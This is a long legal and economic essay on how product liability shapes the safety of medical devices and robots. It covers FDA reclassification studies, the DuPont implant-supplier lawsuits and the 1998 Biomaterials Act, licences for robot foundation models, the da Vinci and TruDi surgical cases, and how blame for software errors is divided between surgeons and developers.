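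Doctors also changed how they treated patients with devices, which Gentry and McMichael interpret as a sign that liability had moved from makers to doctors. A patient who cannot sue the maker has more reason to sue the doctor, as Riegel could have done because his doctor had ignored the label. If doctors became more careful, they may have prevented some injuries. But shifting liability to doctors also moves part of the cost of injuries away from the company best able to improve the device. When a surgeon operates with a robot, there is a similar question of how to divide liability between the surgeon and the maker.

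### Less review and more liability

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, which carry the least risk, generally only have to register their facilities. Class II devices typically need 510(k) clearance, and Class III devices generally need premarket approval. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class, which relaxed their requirements, with similar types whose class had not changed.

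After devices moved from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalizations were 61% to 71% lower than Rogers would otherwise have expected. The chance that somebody filed a patent emphasizing safety in a given year roughly doubled. Deaths probably fell as well, but the estimate is uncertain because they were already rare, at one every five years for an average device type.

Rogers attributes much of this improvement to liability. In the 1990s, many makers of Class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing to their FDA clearance. Once the FDA stopped requiring clearance, they lost that defence and had more to fear if a device injured someone.

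Two comparisons support this explanation. Large firms improved safety more than small ones, which can escape very large damages through bankruptcy. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, whose makers already lacked legal protection, safety did not measurably change. If greater competition or less paperwork had caused the earlier improvement, safety should have improved in 2015 too.

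Devices that moved from Class III to Class II showed no consistent change in safety, and hospitalizations may have risen. According to Rogers, the manufacturers kept much of their legal protection, so they had no new reason to be careful.

The FDA chose fairly low-risk products to deregulate, such as ventilator tubing, so the same policy could do harm if applied to riskier ones. The main figures count injuries without adjusting for how often doctors used the devices, although the pattern was similar for 15 device types where insurance records allowed an adjustment. The legal explanation is also uncertain, because the Supreme Court had already refused in 1996 to let 510(k) clearance block injury claims. It is therefore hard to know how much protection from lawsuits these makers still had when the FDA deregulated their products in the late 1990s.

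The effect of lighter regulation also depended on the age of the technology. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to the less regulated Class II no longer makes safety worse once the type has been in use for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the estimate is about 63 years. By then, makers know the common ways a device fails. Testing before sale is more valuable for a new device because it may have faults that nobody has discovered.

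### Whether markets and regulators make liability redundant

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that lawsuits often add too little safety to justify their cost. A company that sells dangerous products already loses customers, and regulators set safety standards, so only the safety that liability adds beyond this should count as its benefit. The same goes for compensation, because insurance already covers part of many victims' losses. On average, victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive.

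They consider the case for liability weakest for widely sold products such as cars and drugs, because buyers and regulators soon notice problems with them. They add that liability had not measurably improved the safety of any of the few widely sold products that researchers had studied. Their argument does not depend on juries making mistakes or awarding too much.

In a response in the *Harvard Law Review*, law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) argue that this evidence is far too thin to support such a broad conclusion. They also argue that product liability has a purpose besides safety and compensation, which is to let injured people hold a company to account for wronging them. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that their analysis leaves out fairness. Data on devices can help with the disagreement about safety, but they cannot settle how much accountability is worth.

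Research on CT scanners partly supports the sceptics. Galasso and Luo found in an earlier study that innovation increased across the industry, particularly in features that limit radiation, after the news media reported that scanners had given patients radiation overdoses. Companies did not need to lose a lawsuit first. Presumably, hospitals wanted safer scanners and manufacturers saw a chance to sell them. However, the same news stories could have made companies expect more claims, so the study does not show what they would have done without liability.

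Demand for safety may depend on liability. In another study by the same researchers, medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability, compared with states that had not. Doctors who worry about being sued have more reason to want safer devices, which gives manufacturers more reason to develop them. Removing liability could therefore weaken the demand for safety that is supposed to replace it.

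The safety tests in the mass litigation study suggest that lawsuits add some safety to medical devices. This should be difficult, since the FDA already reviews the riskier devices and most buyers are professionals. Rogers's more mixed results indicate that liability works, but that it works best where regulation has been reduced, which is close to what Polinsky and Shavell would predict. Neither study weighs the gain in safety against the legal costs and years of delay, so a sceptic could accept all the findings and still think the lawsuits were too expensive.

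For many robots, though, even the sceptics' argument supports liability. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as people living near a chemical factory, because strangers cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere. The victims in the *Benavides* and Cruise crashes were strangers to the companies. Polinsky and Shavell also think liability is more useful for products that are not widely sold, such as most humanoid robots today.

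### Robots whose software changes weekly

The delay in new products may be the finding that applies least to robots. A new hip implant doesn't help patients who already have the old one, but a robot developer can send a correction to every machine it has sold. The longer it waits, the more injuries and claims the old software can cause. In the earlier example, the old product cost the firm $7 million. If retraining and testing a robot's software cost $500,000, the developer would gain from fixing it unless the update added more than $6.5 million to the cost of existing lawsuits. Waymo's recalls show how quickly a company can make such a correction when a regulator is involved.

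Developers would still worry that a redesign could be used against them in court, but they might respond differently. A developer that releases software every week could mix a safety fix with dozens of routine changes and describe it vaguely, so that nobody could later present it as an admission. The robots would be safer, but other developers would learn less from the mistake. Courts could reduce this problem by not letting claimants use later fixes to prove that the earlier version was defective.

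Frequent updates also make harm harder to trace. A device design may stay the same for years while reports build up, but a software version that is replaced after a week may cause only one or two injuries. Lawyers and regulators would need to know which version each robot was running and what had changed. The hidden FDA reports suggest that secrecy matters too, because lawsuits followed public information. Driverless car crashes are reported to NHTSA, but a warehouse robot's near misses may appear only in its developer's private logs.

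*Riegel* has no close equivalent for most robots, because no federal agency approves household humanoids or driverless cars before sale the way the FDA approves heart valves. Their developers therefore cannot use such an approval to block injury claims. If Congress created an approval system and copied the wording of the 1976 law, the new law could remove those claims without mentioning them. Safety would then depend heavily on how carefully the agency tested each robot and whether it could review updates fast enough for developers to correct dangerous behaviour.

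Liability is also less likely to work as a substitute for testing before sale with robots than it was with ventilator tubing. The deregulated devices that became safer were mostly old products with familiar faults, and the improvement was greatest at large firms. A humanoid that learns its behaviour from data is new, can fail in ways its developer has not imagined, and may come from a start-up that could not pay for a serious accident. Rogers suggests requiring small device makers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their safety. This could also help with small robot companies, but insurers would have little past data to judge them by.

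Customer demand alone may not lead firms to add every safety feature. In *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2023) advise device firms to consider liability when they first design a product, and note that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and how well they protect the firm against lawsuits. A robot's buyer might pay extra for a gripper that does not crush the buyer's fingers, but less for a sensor that protects visitors or passers-by. The maker's incentive to add the sensor therefore depends more on liability.

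Researchers could eventually measure liability's effect on robots more accurately than its effect on medical devices. Nobody knew how many patients had used each device, but driverless cars record every mile, and other robots could record their hours of use and software version. If developers published these figures, researchers could compare injury rates before and after a lawsuit and tell whether injuries fell because the robots became safer or because people stopped using them.

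## How liability reached the suppliers of medical implants

Injury claims can slow innovation even at firms that nobody is suing, by driving away a supplier they depend on. This happened in the early 1990s, when patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, the chemical company that supplied a few cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Other large suppliers left too, and American firms patented far fewer new implants. Companies that supply AI models to robot makers could face similar claims, although they can often do more than a polymer maker to prevent injuries.

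### The claims against DuPont

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the temporomandibular joint, the hinge of the jaw. The FDA allowed its implant onto the market in 1983 after expert panels reviewed clinical trials, and oral surgeons quickly adopted it. Several years later, surgeons began to find that the implants were fragmenting and nearby bone was wasting away. In January 1990, the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more. Vitek filed for bankruptcy that June.

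Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. A 2019 working version of *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) reports 651 lawsuits across more than 40 states, involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, so the company had earned only a few thousand dollars from the product. Defending the lawsuits took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

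DuPont had tried to protect itself by telling implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that the makers had to rely on their own medical judgment. It often cited research on bad reactions to finished implants. American courts also generally protected suppliers of sound, general-purpose materials. These protections help explain why DuPont won, but they did not stop patients from suing. Meanwhile, recipients of silicone breast implants were suing silicone suppliers, including General Electric and Union Carbide.

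DuPont responded by refusing to supply implants meant to stay in the body for more than 30 days. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared product liability suits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

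### Why a five-cent sale was not worth the risk

DuPont spent about $25,000 per implant recipient on legal costs. At five cents an implant, it would have had to supply 500,000 implants to pay for defending one claim.

Suppose a supplier sells material for 10,000 implants and receives $500 in total. The implants fail, their maker goes bankrupt, and 1% of the patients sue the supplier for their whole loss of $500,000 each. Each claim costs $25,000 to defend, and the supplier has a 2% chance of losing it. The expected cost is

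100 × ($25,000 + 0.02 × $500,000) = $3.5 million

or $350 per implant. More than 70% of this is the cost of defence, so the supplier is in trouble even if courts almost always clear it.

Galasso and Luo suggest several reasons why suppliers mostly left the implant market instead of raising their prices, even though a heart valve maker might have paid $350 for a material it could not replace. Suppliers often sold through wholesalers, and implant makers could buy the same polymer second-hand, so charging them a higher price was difficult. Writing separate contracts with many small customers would have cost too much. Suppliers and implant makers would also have had to agree on how dangerous each implant was, which nobody knew.

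Their model shows when a supplier leaves. Implant makers buy 1 − p units at price p, and each unit brings the supplier an expected liability of l. The supplier maximises (p − l)(1 − p), so it charges

p = (1 + l)/2

The price rises with liability until l reaches 1. Above 1, no implant maker will pay enough, so the supplier earns more by selling only to other industries. If the market in those industries is θ times as large as the implant market, the supplier loses 1/(1 + θ) of its profit by leaving the implant market. Polymer sales for implants were about 0.005% of sales to other industries, so θ is about 20,000 and the lost profit is also about 0.005%. The model therefore predicts that research on implants will fall while research on polymers hardly changes.

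### The fall in implant patents

Galasso and Luo tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how an affected group changed with how an unaffected group changed over the same period. They counted patent applications from 1985 to 1995 in 2,696 narrow categories of medical technology. A category counted as implant technology if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants, according to a keyword search. They left out jaw and breast implants, because the failures themselves could have discouraged research there. The equation was

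Patents = α + β(Implant × After) + δ + f + ε

Implant is 1 for implant categories, and After is 1 from 1990 onwards. The other terms mean the same as in the earlier equation for mass litigation, with f adjusting for lasting differences between categories. The estimate of β was −0.56 patents per category per year. Other device categories averaged 2.06 patents a year after 1990, and implant categories had averaged 0.52 fewer before then, so the researchers would have expected 1.54 patents a year in each implant category. The estimated shortfall of 0.56 is 36% of that number.

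The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. The gap between them opened that year and grew to almost 0.9 patents by 1995, as more suppliers left the market.

| Comparison | Change after 1990 |
|---|---|
| Implants and other medical devices | 36% fewer implant patents |
| Implants and drugs | similar fall in implant patents |
| American and foreign firms' implant patents | larger fall among American firms |
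| FDA applications for high-risk implants and other high-risk devices | about 50% fewer for implants, but less precise |
| Polymers used in implants and other chemicals | no clear change in polymer patents |

The comparison with foreign firms is the best evidence that lost supplies caused the fall. Foreign firms selling in the United States faced the same injury law and the same customers, but they could more easily buy from foreign suppliers that had few American assets to lose. Hospital records showed no clear drop in implant operations, so falling demand is an unlikely explanation. Some firms may have moved their research from implants to other devices, but Galasso and Luo calculate that this explains at most 17% of the effect.

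Small and large firms both patented less. Patenting fell less at the six largest firms, probably because they could offer suppliers better indemnities and insurance. DuPont's own polymer research did not decline.

Galasso and Luo roughly estimate that the missing devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year. This figure does not fully count the injuries patients avoided because dangerous implants never reached the market. The study did not measure whether implants became safer. DuPont neither designed nor tested the implants, and its main possible precaution was to stop supplying material for them, so the lawsuits probably did little to encourage safer design there.

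### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Congress tried to bring suppliers back with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. The Act generally protects a company that supplies a material or component for an implant from liability to patients. The company can still be liable if it also made or sold the implant, or if what it supplied failed to meet the agreed or published specifications and that failure caused the harm. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss the claim at the start. Until the court rules, the patient can demand almost no evidence from the supplier except about the specifications.

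Early dismissal reduces the largest cost in the earlier example. If each dismissal cost the supplier $2,000 and removed the risk of losing, the expected cost would fall from $350 to $20 per implant. That is still far more than five cents, but the cost would fall further because fewer patients would sue a supplier they did not expect to beat.

Congress said that the Act does not protect negligent suppliers. After the final judgment in the case against the implant maker, the maker or the patient has 90 days to ask the court to bring back a dismissed supplier. To do so, the court must find that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm. If the patient makes the request, the court must also find that the other defendants are unlikely to pay in full. However, the judge decides this from evidence already in the record, and the Act will have kept out most of the supplier's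 files, so a patient whose proof is in those files may never get to use it.

Implant patenting by American firms returned to its earlier level, relative to other devices, four or five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because implant makers had also found new materials and offered suppliers stronger indemnities. Patenting did not rise above its earlier level to make up for the lost years, so the litigation seems to have prevented some research rather than delayed it. According to a lawyer cited by Galasso and Luo, suppliers had used the Act in five court cases by 2016 and won them all.

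The Act may also discourage suppliers from sharing what they know. Medmarc's *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, a guide from a company that insures device firms, advises suppliers to avoid discussing product design with manufacturers or recommending particular uses. This is sensible legal advice, but a supplier that follows it might not mention that its plastic crumbles under pressure. It would be more dangerous if the developer of a robot's AI model withheld similar information.

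### What robot model licences promise

A robot maker can now build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that one company trains and others adapt. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 turns camera images, spoken or written instructions and the positions of a robot's joints into motor commands. Its weights are open, so robot makers can download and modify it. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as "factory-floor ready". Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a closed model that customers use through an online service. It interprets scenes and plans tasks, while other software moves the robot.

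The licences promise much less than the marketing. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) give no warranty that its robotics models will perform safely on a customer's hardware, and warn that the models may act unpredictably. Customers operate their robots "completely at [their] own risk". They must not use the models in healthcare, transportation or any other setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, this restriction excludes almost any robot strong enough to hurt people nearby. Yet *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest robot model as an advance for "real-world environments". Large robot makers may negotiate better terms privately.

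NVIDIA's open model licence allows commercial use, but provides the models "as is" and excludes NVIDIA's liability to users as far as the law permits (NVIDIA, 2025). Users must also indemnify NVIDIA against claims by third parties. A user who disables a safety guardrail without adding a similar one loses the licence, a condition that could make robots safer. NVIDIA's *Explainability* page for the previous version of GR00T states that the company did not test the model for applications requiring functional safety. It leaves users to add the necessary safeguards and warns that the model may perform poorly when furniture, objects or lighting change, as they do in homes.

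These terms bind the robot maker but not a worker injured by the robot, who can still sue the model's developer. The developer then has to rely on the indemnity. If it pays the worker $2 million and the robot maker has only $300,000, the developer loses $1.7 million. A large AI company that supplies small robot makers is therefore in much the same position as DuPont was with Vitek. NVIDIA charges nothing for the licence, so it has even less direct revenue to set against a claim, though it sells the chips that run the model.

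Google's ban on dangerous uses resembles DuPont's early statements that its materials were not for medical use. The ban would work more like DuPont's later refusal to sell if Google checked how customers used the model and cut off violators.

### When a model supplier can be liable

Under existing American law, a company that sells off-the-shelf parts often avoids liability if it stays out of the final product's design, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ. The company can be liable if the part itself is defective, or if it substantially participates in building the part into the product.

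A court has begun to apply this rule to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that she could proceed against Google as a component maker. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that she alleged Google had contributed technology to the app and provided the computing infrastructure it needed. The judge had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Google was at fault.

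A robot maker's customers could make a similar argument if a model developer had helped adapt its model to the robot. Developers therefore have a reason to follow Medmarc's advice and stay out of robot makers' design work, even when their help would make the robot safer. Staying out would not protect them if a court found the model itself defective, which could happen if the same dangerous behaviour appeared in several makers' robots.

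### Who can prevent a behavioural fault

The model's developer is often best placed to correct what a robot has learned. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume work only once the area is clear. A customer could not easily add this ability to a closed model, since Google keeps the weights and forbids customers from extracting them. When the developer improves the model, every robot maker that uses it can benefit.

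In the earlier example of 10,000 robots, testing cost $2 million and prevented $3 million of harm a year. Suppose instead that 20 companies each make 500 of those robots, all running the same model. Each company would save only $150,000 a year from the testing, so none would pay for it alone. The developer could test the model once for everyone, but it would save nothing in damages by doing so if indemnities pass every claim to the robot makers.

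In theory, the 20 companies could together pay the developer for a safer model. Galasso and Luo note that it would not matter which firm was liable if nobody could go bankrupt and bargaining were easy, because prices would adjust. But small robot makers may struggle to organise a joint payment, or to judge whether the model they are paying for is safer.

The developer of an AI model may know little about the robot that uses it or where that robot works. NVIDIA lists three robots on which it validated its GR00T N1.7 model, and expects customers to train the model further on their own robots. An arm movement that is harmless in a light tabletop robot might break someone's wrist in a heavy humanoid. The robot maker chooses the strength of the motors, the speed limits and the emergency stop. Its extra training could also weaken safe behaviour the original model had learned. Google DeepMind's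 *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that its models' ability to stop when people approach is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. A careful robot maker would therefore add separate sensors and force limits that work even when the model makes a mistake.

### Keeping suppliers responsible for their own models

Copying the 1998 Act would keep model developers in the robot market but remove much of their reason to do safety work. The Act makes suppliers liable for failing to meet specifications, and a developer could avoid most of that liability by promising nothing. Strict liability for every robot accident would preserve the incentive but could drive developers out of the market. Galasso and Luo write that large suppliers might withdraw from AI and robotics because many of their customers are start-ups and the harms are hard to predict. If a developer withdrew a closed model, robots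 already in use could stop working. The developer of an open-weight model could not take back existing copies, but it could stop providing fixes.

A better rule would make the robot maker pay victims first and require it to carry insurance, so that fewer victims would have to sue a supplier because the maker was bankrupt. The model's developer would be liable for its own negligence, such as skipping reasonable tests or ignoring reports that the model moved robots dangerously close to people. A developer that tested properly could expect to owe nothing, which would give it a reason to test and to stay in the market.

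Courts would have to refuse to enforce indemnities for the developer's own negligence, or the robot maker would end up paying for that negligence anyway. They should also not count safety advice or help with testing as participation in the robot's design. Otherwise, developers would reduce their legal risk by leaving customers to find the model's faults themselves.

Early dismissal would still be useful when the fault lay in the robot or the maker's extra training. But the developer should first have to hand over its test results and incident reports for the version involved, because the victim has no other way to learn what the developer knew. This would cost more than dismissal under the 1998 Act. To help victims, Ramakrishnan also proposes adding a malfunction doctrine to negligence law, modelled on the one in product liability that lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed.

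Experts could often trace a fault by running the original model on the camera images and instructions that the robot recorded before the accident. If the original model makes the same mistake, its developer probably bears some responsibility. If only the adapted version makes it, the robot maker's training is more likely the cause. This method works best with open-weight models, since anyone can keep a copy. The developer of a closed model would have to preserve old versions. A robot with unusual hardware may not be able to run the original model.

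## Surgical robots and the surgeon's share of the blame

The maker of a surgical robot can argue that a trained professional chose to use the machine and was operating it when the patient was hurt, a defence most robot makers lack. American law strengthens this defence by letting the maker of a medical device warn the doctor instead of the patient. The maker therefore has good reason to write warnings and train surgeons. Warnings and training can make operations safer, but they also give the maker evidence against a surgeon who makes a mistake.

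The Washington Supreme Court narrowed the defence in 2017, when it held that the maker of the da Vinci robot also had to warn the hospital that bought it. More recent lawsuits concern AI software that shows surgeons where their instruments are. Blaming the surgeon is harder to justify in those cases, because a surgeon may have no way of knowing that the display is wrong.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

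Under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor, who then decides what to tell them. Washington's highest court applied the rule in 1978 to a contraceptive device that could perforate the uterus. The maker had warned the doctor of this danger, so it did not have to warn the patient.

The court reasoned that a patient can get such a product only through a doctor, who knows both the product and the patient. Patients also rely mainly on their doctor's judgment. This reasoning makes sense for decisions such as whether an operation's benefits justify its risks. The rule protects patients less well if the doctor ignores the warning, has financial ties to the maker or cannot detect the danger.

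### The operation on Fred Taylor

The da Vinci system lets a surgeon operate through small incisions by controlling robotic instruments remotely. According to the Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), surgeons used it for about 84% of prostate removals in the United States. Its maker, Intuitive Surgical, required surgeons to complete two operations under supervision and advised them to start with simple cases. The company also told them to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head-down.

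In September 2008, Scott Bildsten performed his first unsupervised da Vinci operation, on Fred Taylor, who had prostate cancer. Bildsten had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery, but only two with the robot. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three lower abdominal operations. Bildsten knew that Taylor was not an ideal candidate and, because of Taylor's weight, did not tilt him as advised.

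During the operation, Bildsten found a tear in Taylor's rectal wall. Taylor suffered respiratory and kidney failure, became incontinent and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued Bildsten, the hospital and others, and later added Intuitive. Everyone except Intuitive settled before the trial, and Taylor's widow, Josette, continued the case after his death. The trial judge let only the failure-to-warn claim go to the jury. Intuitive called a urologist who testified that Bildsten had been negligent. The jury found that Intuitive was not negligent in how it warned Bildsten.

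Josette Taylor had also argued that Intuitive had a duty to train surgeons, but she did not pursue this in the state's highest court, so the court never decided whether two supervised operations were enough training. Experts had testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot.

### The duty to warn the hospital

The Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because the judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn Harrison Medical Center, the hospital that bought the robot. State law requires a maker to provide warnings "with the product", which the court took to mean that the buyer must receive them. The learned-intermediary rule did not excuse Intuitive from warning the hospital, because a doctor passes the maker's warnings to the patient, not to the hospital.

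The court also reasoned that hospitals need to understand the robot's dangers because they decide which surgeons may use it and owe patients a duty to check that those surgeons are competent. Harrison let surgeons work unsupervised after two supervised operations, while two other Washington hospitals required three and four. A hospital that understands the dangers can set stricter requirements. The court compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual just as its pilots do.

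The ruling also made the claim easier to prove by applying strict liability instead of negligence to the adequacy of the warnings. However, the court allowed the new jury to consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a superseding cause, which would break the link between Intuitive's fault and the injury. If the jury found that it was, Intuitive would owe nothing even if it had failed to warn the hospital properly.

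Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital and that strict liability applied, but she dissented because she thought Intuitive owed this duty to the hospital, not to the Taylors. In her view, only the hospital could sue over a failure to warn it, and Josette Taylor had already settled her claim that the hospital should not have cleared Bildsten to use the robot. A weakness of this approach is that a hospital could give up its right to sue in the purchase contract. Patients do not sign that contract, so the majority's rule makes it harder for the maker to avoid liability this way.

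The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), which later supported Tesla in *Benavides*, objected that a warning makes a product safer only if it reaches the user, and that the user of a surgical device is the doctor. But Bildsten had received the warnings and operated anyway, so another warning to him would probably have changed nothing. The hospital, Harrison, could have required him to do more supervised operations first, though nobody knows whether it would have. The state's hospital association sided with Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not best placed to decide which procedure a patient should have.

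A maker can cheaply comply with the ruling by sending the hospital a copy of the surgeon's manual. Patients benefit only if the hospital then changes which surgeons it approves or which patients those surgeons may operate on.

### Other da Vinci claims

Taylor's case was one of many. Intuitive Surgical disclosed in its annual report for 2014 that it faced claims over alleged defects, inadequate warnings and poor training of surgeons. Some of its product liability insurers had sued to cancel its cover. Insurance normally weakens a maker's incentive to prevent injuries, but a maker whose insurers may refuse to pay has more reason to prevent them.

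Intuitive still faced lawsuits in several state and federal courts in 2025, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts for that year. Patients or their families allege that the company designed the robot badly, did not give medical staff adequate training resources and misrepresented the risks. Intuitive disputes this. It bases its estimate of what the cases will cost on negotiations with the claimants' lawyers, which suggests that it expects to settle many of them, but the note does not give the amount.

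Repeated claims about training give Intuitive a reason to improve it. They do not prove that the training was inadequate, or that the company changed it because of the lawsuits. Settlements also leave other makers unsure how much training is enough, because no court rules on the question.

### AI-assisted navigation in sinus surgery

Bildsten knew that he was departing from the maker's advice. By contrast, two Texas patients who suffered strokes after sinus surgery allege that software misled their surgeon. He was using the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi is not a robot, because the surgeon still moves the instruments, but a robot that relied on a similar map could make the same kind of mistake.

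Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon selects. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before this change and at least 100 since, about a ninefold increase in the yearly rate.

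The increase in reports does not show that the AI made TruDi more dangerous. The reports are unconfirmed, several can describe the same incident, and wider use of the device could explain the increase, as with other FDA reports. At least 10 of the later reports involved injured patients, and in most of these, TruDi allegedly showed instruments in the wrong place.

Marc Dean operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Both patients suffered damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. Both sued Acclarent, which denies their allegations and says that it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries.

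| Question | What the patients allege | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Did TruDi mislead the surgeon? | It "misled and misdirected" Dean during Ralph's operation | Ralph's lawyer said Dean's records showed he did not know he was near the artery |
| Did the AI cause the error? | The AI made TruDi inaccurate and unreliable | No public evidence separates the AI from the rest of the system or from the surgeon's actions |
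| Did Acclarent release the AI too early? | It aimed for only 80% accuracy in some features and ignored Dean's warning | Reuters could not confirm the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting documents secret |
| Has TruDi shown an instrument in the wrong place? | Yes, in both operations | Yes, with a different instrument, according to a 2023 recall |

The recall is the best evidence that a change in TruDi's software could cause a location error. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerned a curette, a scraping instrument, whose tip was not where the screen showed it. The agency attributed the error to a "software design change" and listed leaking brain fluid and damage to the base of the skull among the possible results. But the FDA did not mention AI in the notice, and the curette is a different instrument from the balloon used to widen the sinuses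 in Ralph's and Fernihough's operations.

The learned-intermediary rule also assumes that the doctor exercises independent judgment. Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi. This does not prove that the money affected his judgment, and companies often need surgeons' help to test and improve devices. But the payments make it harder to treat him simply as his patients' independent safeguard against a faulty product.

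Before deciding whether to sue Acclarent, Ralph tried to find out what the AI had done. Her lawyer wanted to know who had supplied the AI and who had checked that it was not making "predictive guesses" about a patient's anatomy. A trial judge ordered the company to answer questions under oath. The Texas Court of Appeals cancelled that order in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), two weeks before her deadline to sue. The judges held that she had not shown why she needed the testimony so early, and that she already had some evidence of a defect. Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the supplier.

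Ralph could still seek the evidence after filing a lawsuit, but the decision meant she had to start an expensive case without knowing whether the software was to blame. In *AI Litigation Update*, a commentary from the law firm Manatt, Bishop points out that courts have yet to decide how to divide liability among the AI's supplier, the device maker and the doctor. If courts divide it by fault, they will need the kind of information Ralph was trying to get.

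### Who pays when medical software is wrong

Patients often struggle to win these cases, whoever was to blame. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries linked to AI or other software, both inside and outside medicine. Claimants often lost against developers because they could not show which part of the software's design was defective, although they could show that it had failed. Proving a doctor negligent is also hard, because software that is accurate for most patients can be unreliable for a few, so the doctor may have had no reason to distrust it.

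A patient can therefore lose lawsuits against both the developer and the doctor. Neither then pays for the error, so liability gives them no reason to prevent the next one.

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) shows how a contract can push liability towards doctors. A heart-screening program wrongly classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal". The doctors followed the result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, on the theory that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave doctors the final decision and partly because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

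If other courts follow *Sampson*, a developer could reduce its liability by adding a sentence to its licence, without making the software more accurate. Mello and Guha found that courts disagree on this, and some have allowed negligence claims against developers. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, a court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's confusing interface had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. That decision gives developers a reason to design software that reduces human error.

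Published decisions are a poor guide to who usually pays, because they leave out injuries that never led to a claim and most cases that settled early. Few of the 51 decisions involved AI, but Mello and Guha found that courts tend to treat AI like any other software. A ruling about an old program could therefore affect claims over a surgical robot that learned its behaviour.

Hospitals and vendors can also agree in advance on who will pay. Under a hold-harmless clause, a hospital promises not to hold the vendor responsible for certain losses and may also agree to cover claims by patients. Suppose a navigation error causes a $1 million injury, and a court attributes 80% of the blame to the software and 20% to the hospital's use of it. A clause covering the vendor's share would leave the hospital paying the full $1 million, although it could not have corrected the software.

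Mello and Guha recommend a different split, in which developers pay for errors in the software's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. In the example, the developer would pay $800,000. They think hospitals can obtain such terms because many AI developers are competing for their business. Hospitals can also ask how the developer tested the model and require the developer to carry a minimum amount of insurance. This advice isn't evidence of what hospitals usually sign, and a small clinic would probably have less bargaining power than a large hospital group.

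### Whether the surgeon can prevent the error

The best argument for making surgeons pay is that they can often prevent an injury more easily than anyone else. The surgeon sees the patient, knows their history and can stop the operation. In Taylor's case, Bildsten could easily have avoided the robot's risks by choosing open surgery, which he had done at least 80 times, and no engineer at Intuitive could have made that decision for him.

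This argument is weaker when the surgeon has to detect a hidden software error. Suppose surgeons use a navigation system in 20,000 operations a year, and it shows an instrument in the wrong place in one operation out of every 1,000. Each of these 20 errors causes $500,000 of harm unless the surgeon notices it, so the total expected harm is $10 million. Checking the position in another way costs $300 per operation, or $6 million a year. The check is worth its cost if

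d × q × h > c

where d is the share of errors it catches, q the chance of an error, h the harm and c the cost of checking. Here, q × h is $500 per operation, so surgeons must catch more than 60% of the errors. If they catch 80%, the check prevents $8 million of harm. If they catch only 30%, it prevents $3 million and costs twice that.

Now suppose the developer could halve the number of errors by spending $2 million a year on better training data and testing. That would prevent $5 million of harm, for less than surgeons could prevent it. Checks by surgeons would still cost $6 million, but even perfect checks could prevent only the remaining $5 million of harm, so they would no longer be worth the cost. As software improves, it makes less sense to rely on a person checking every operation.

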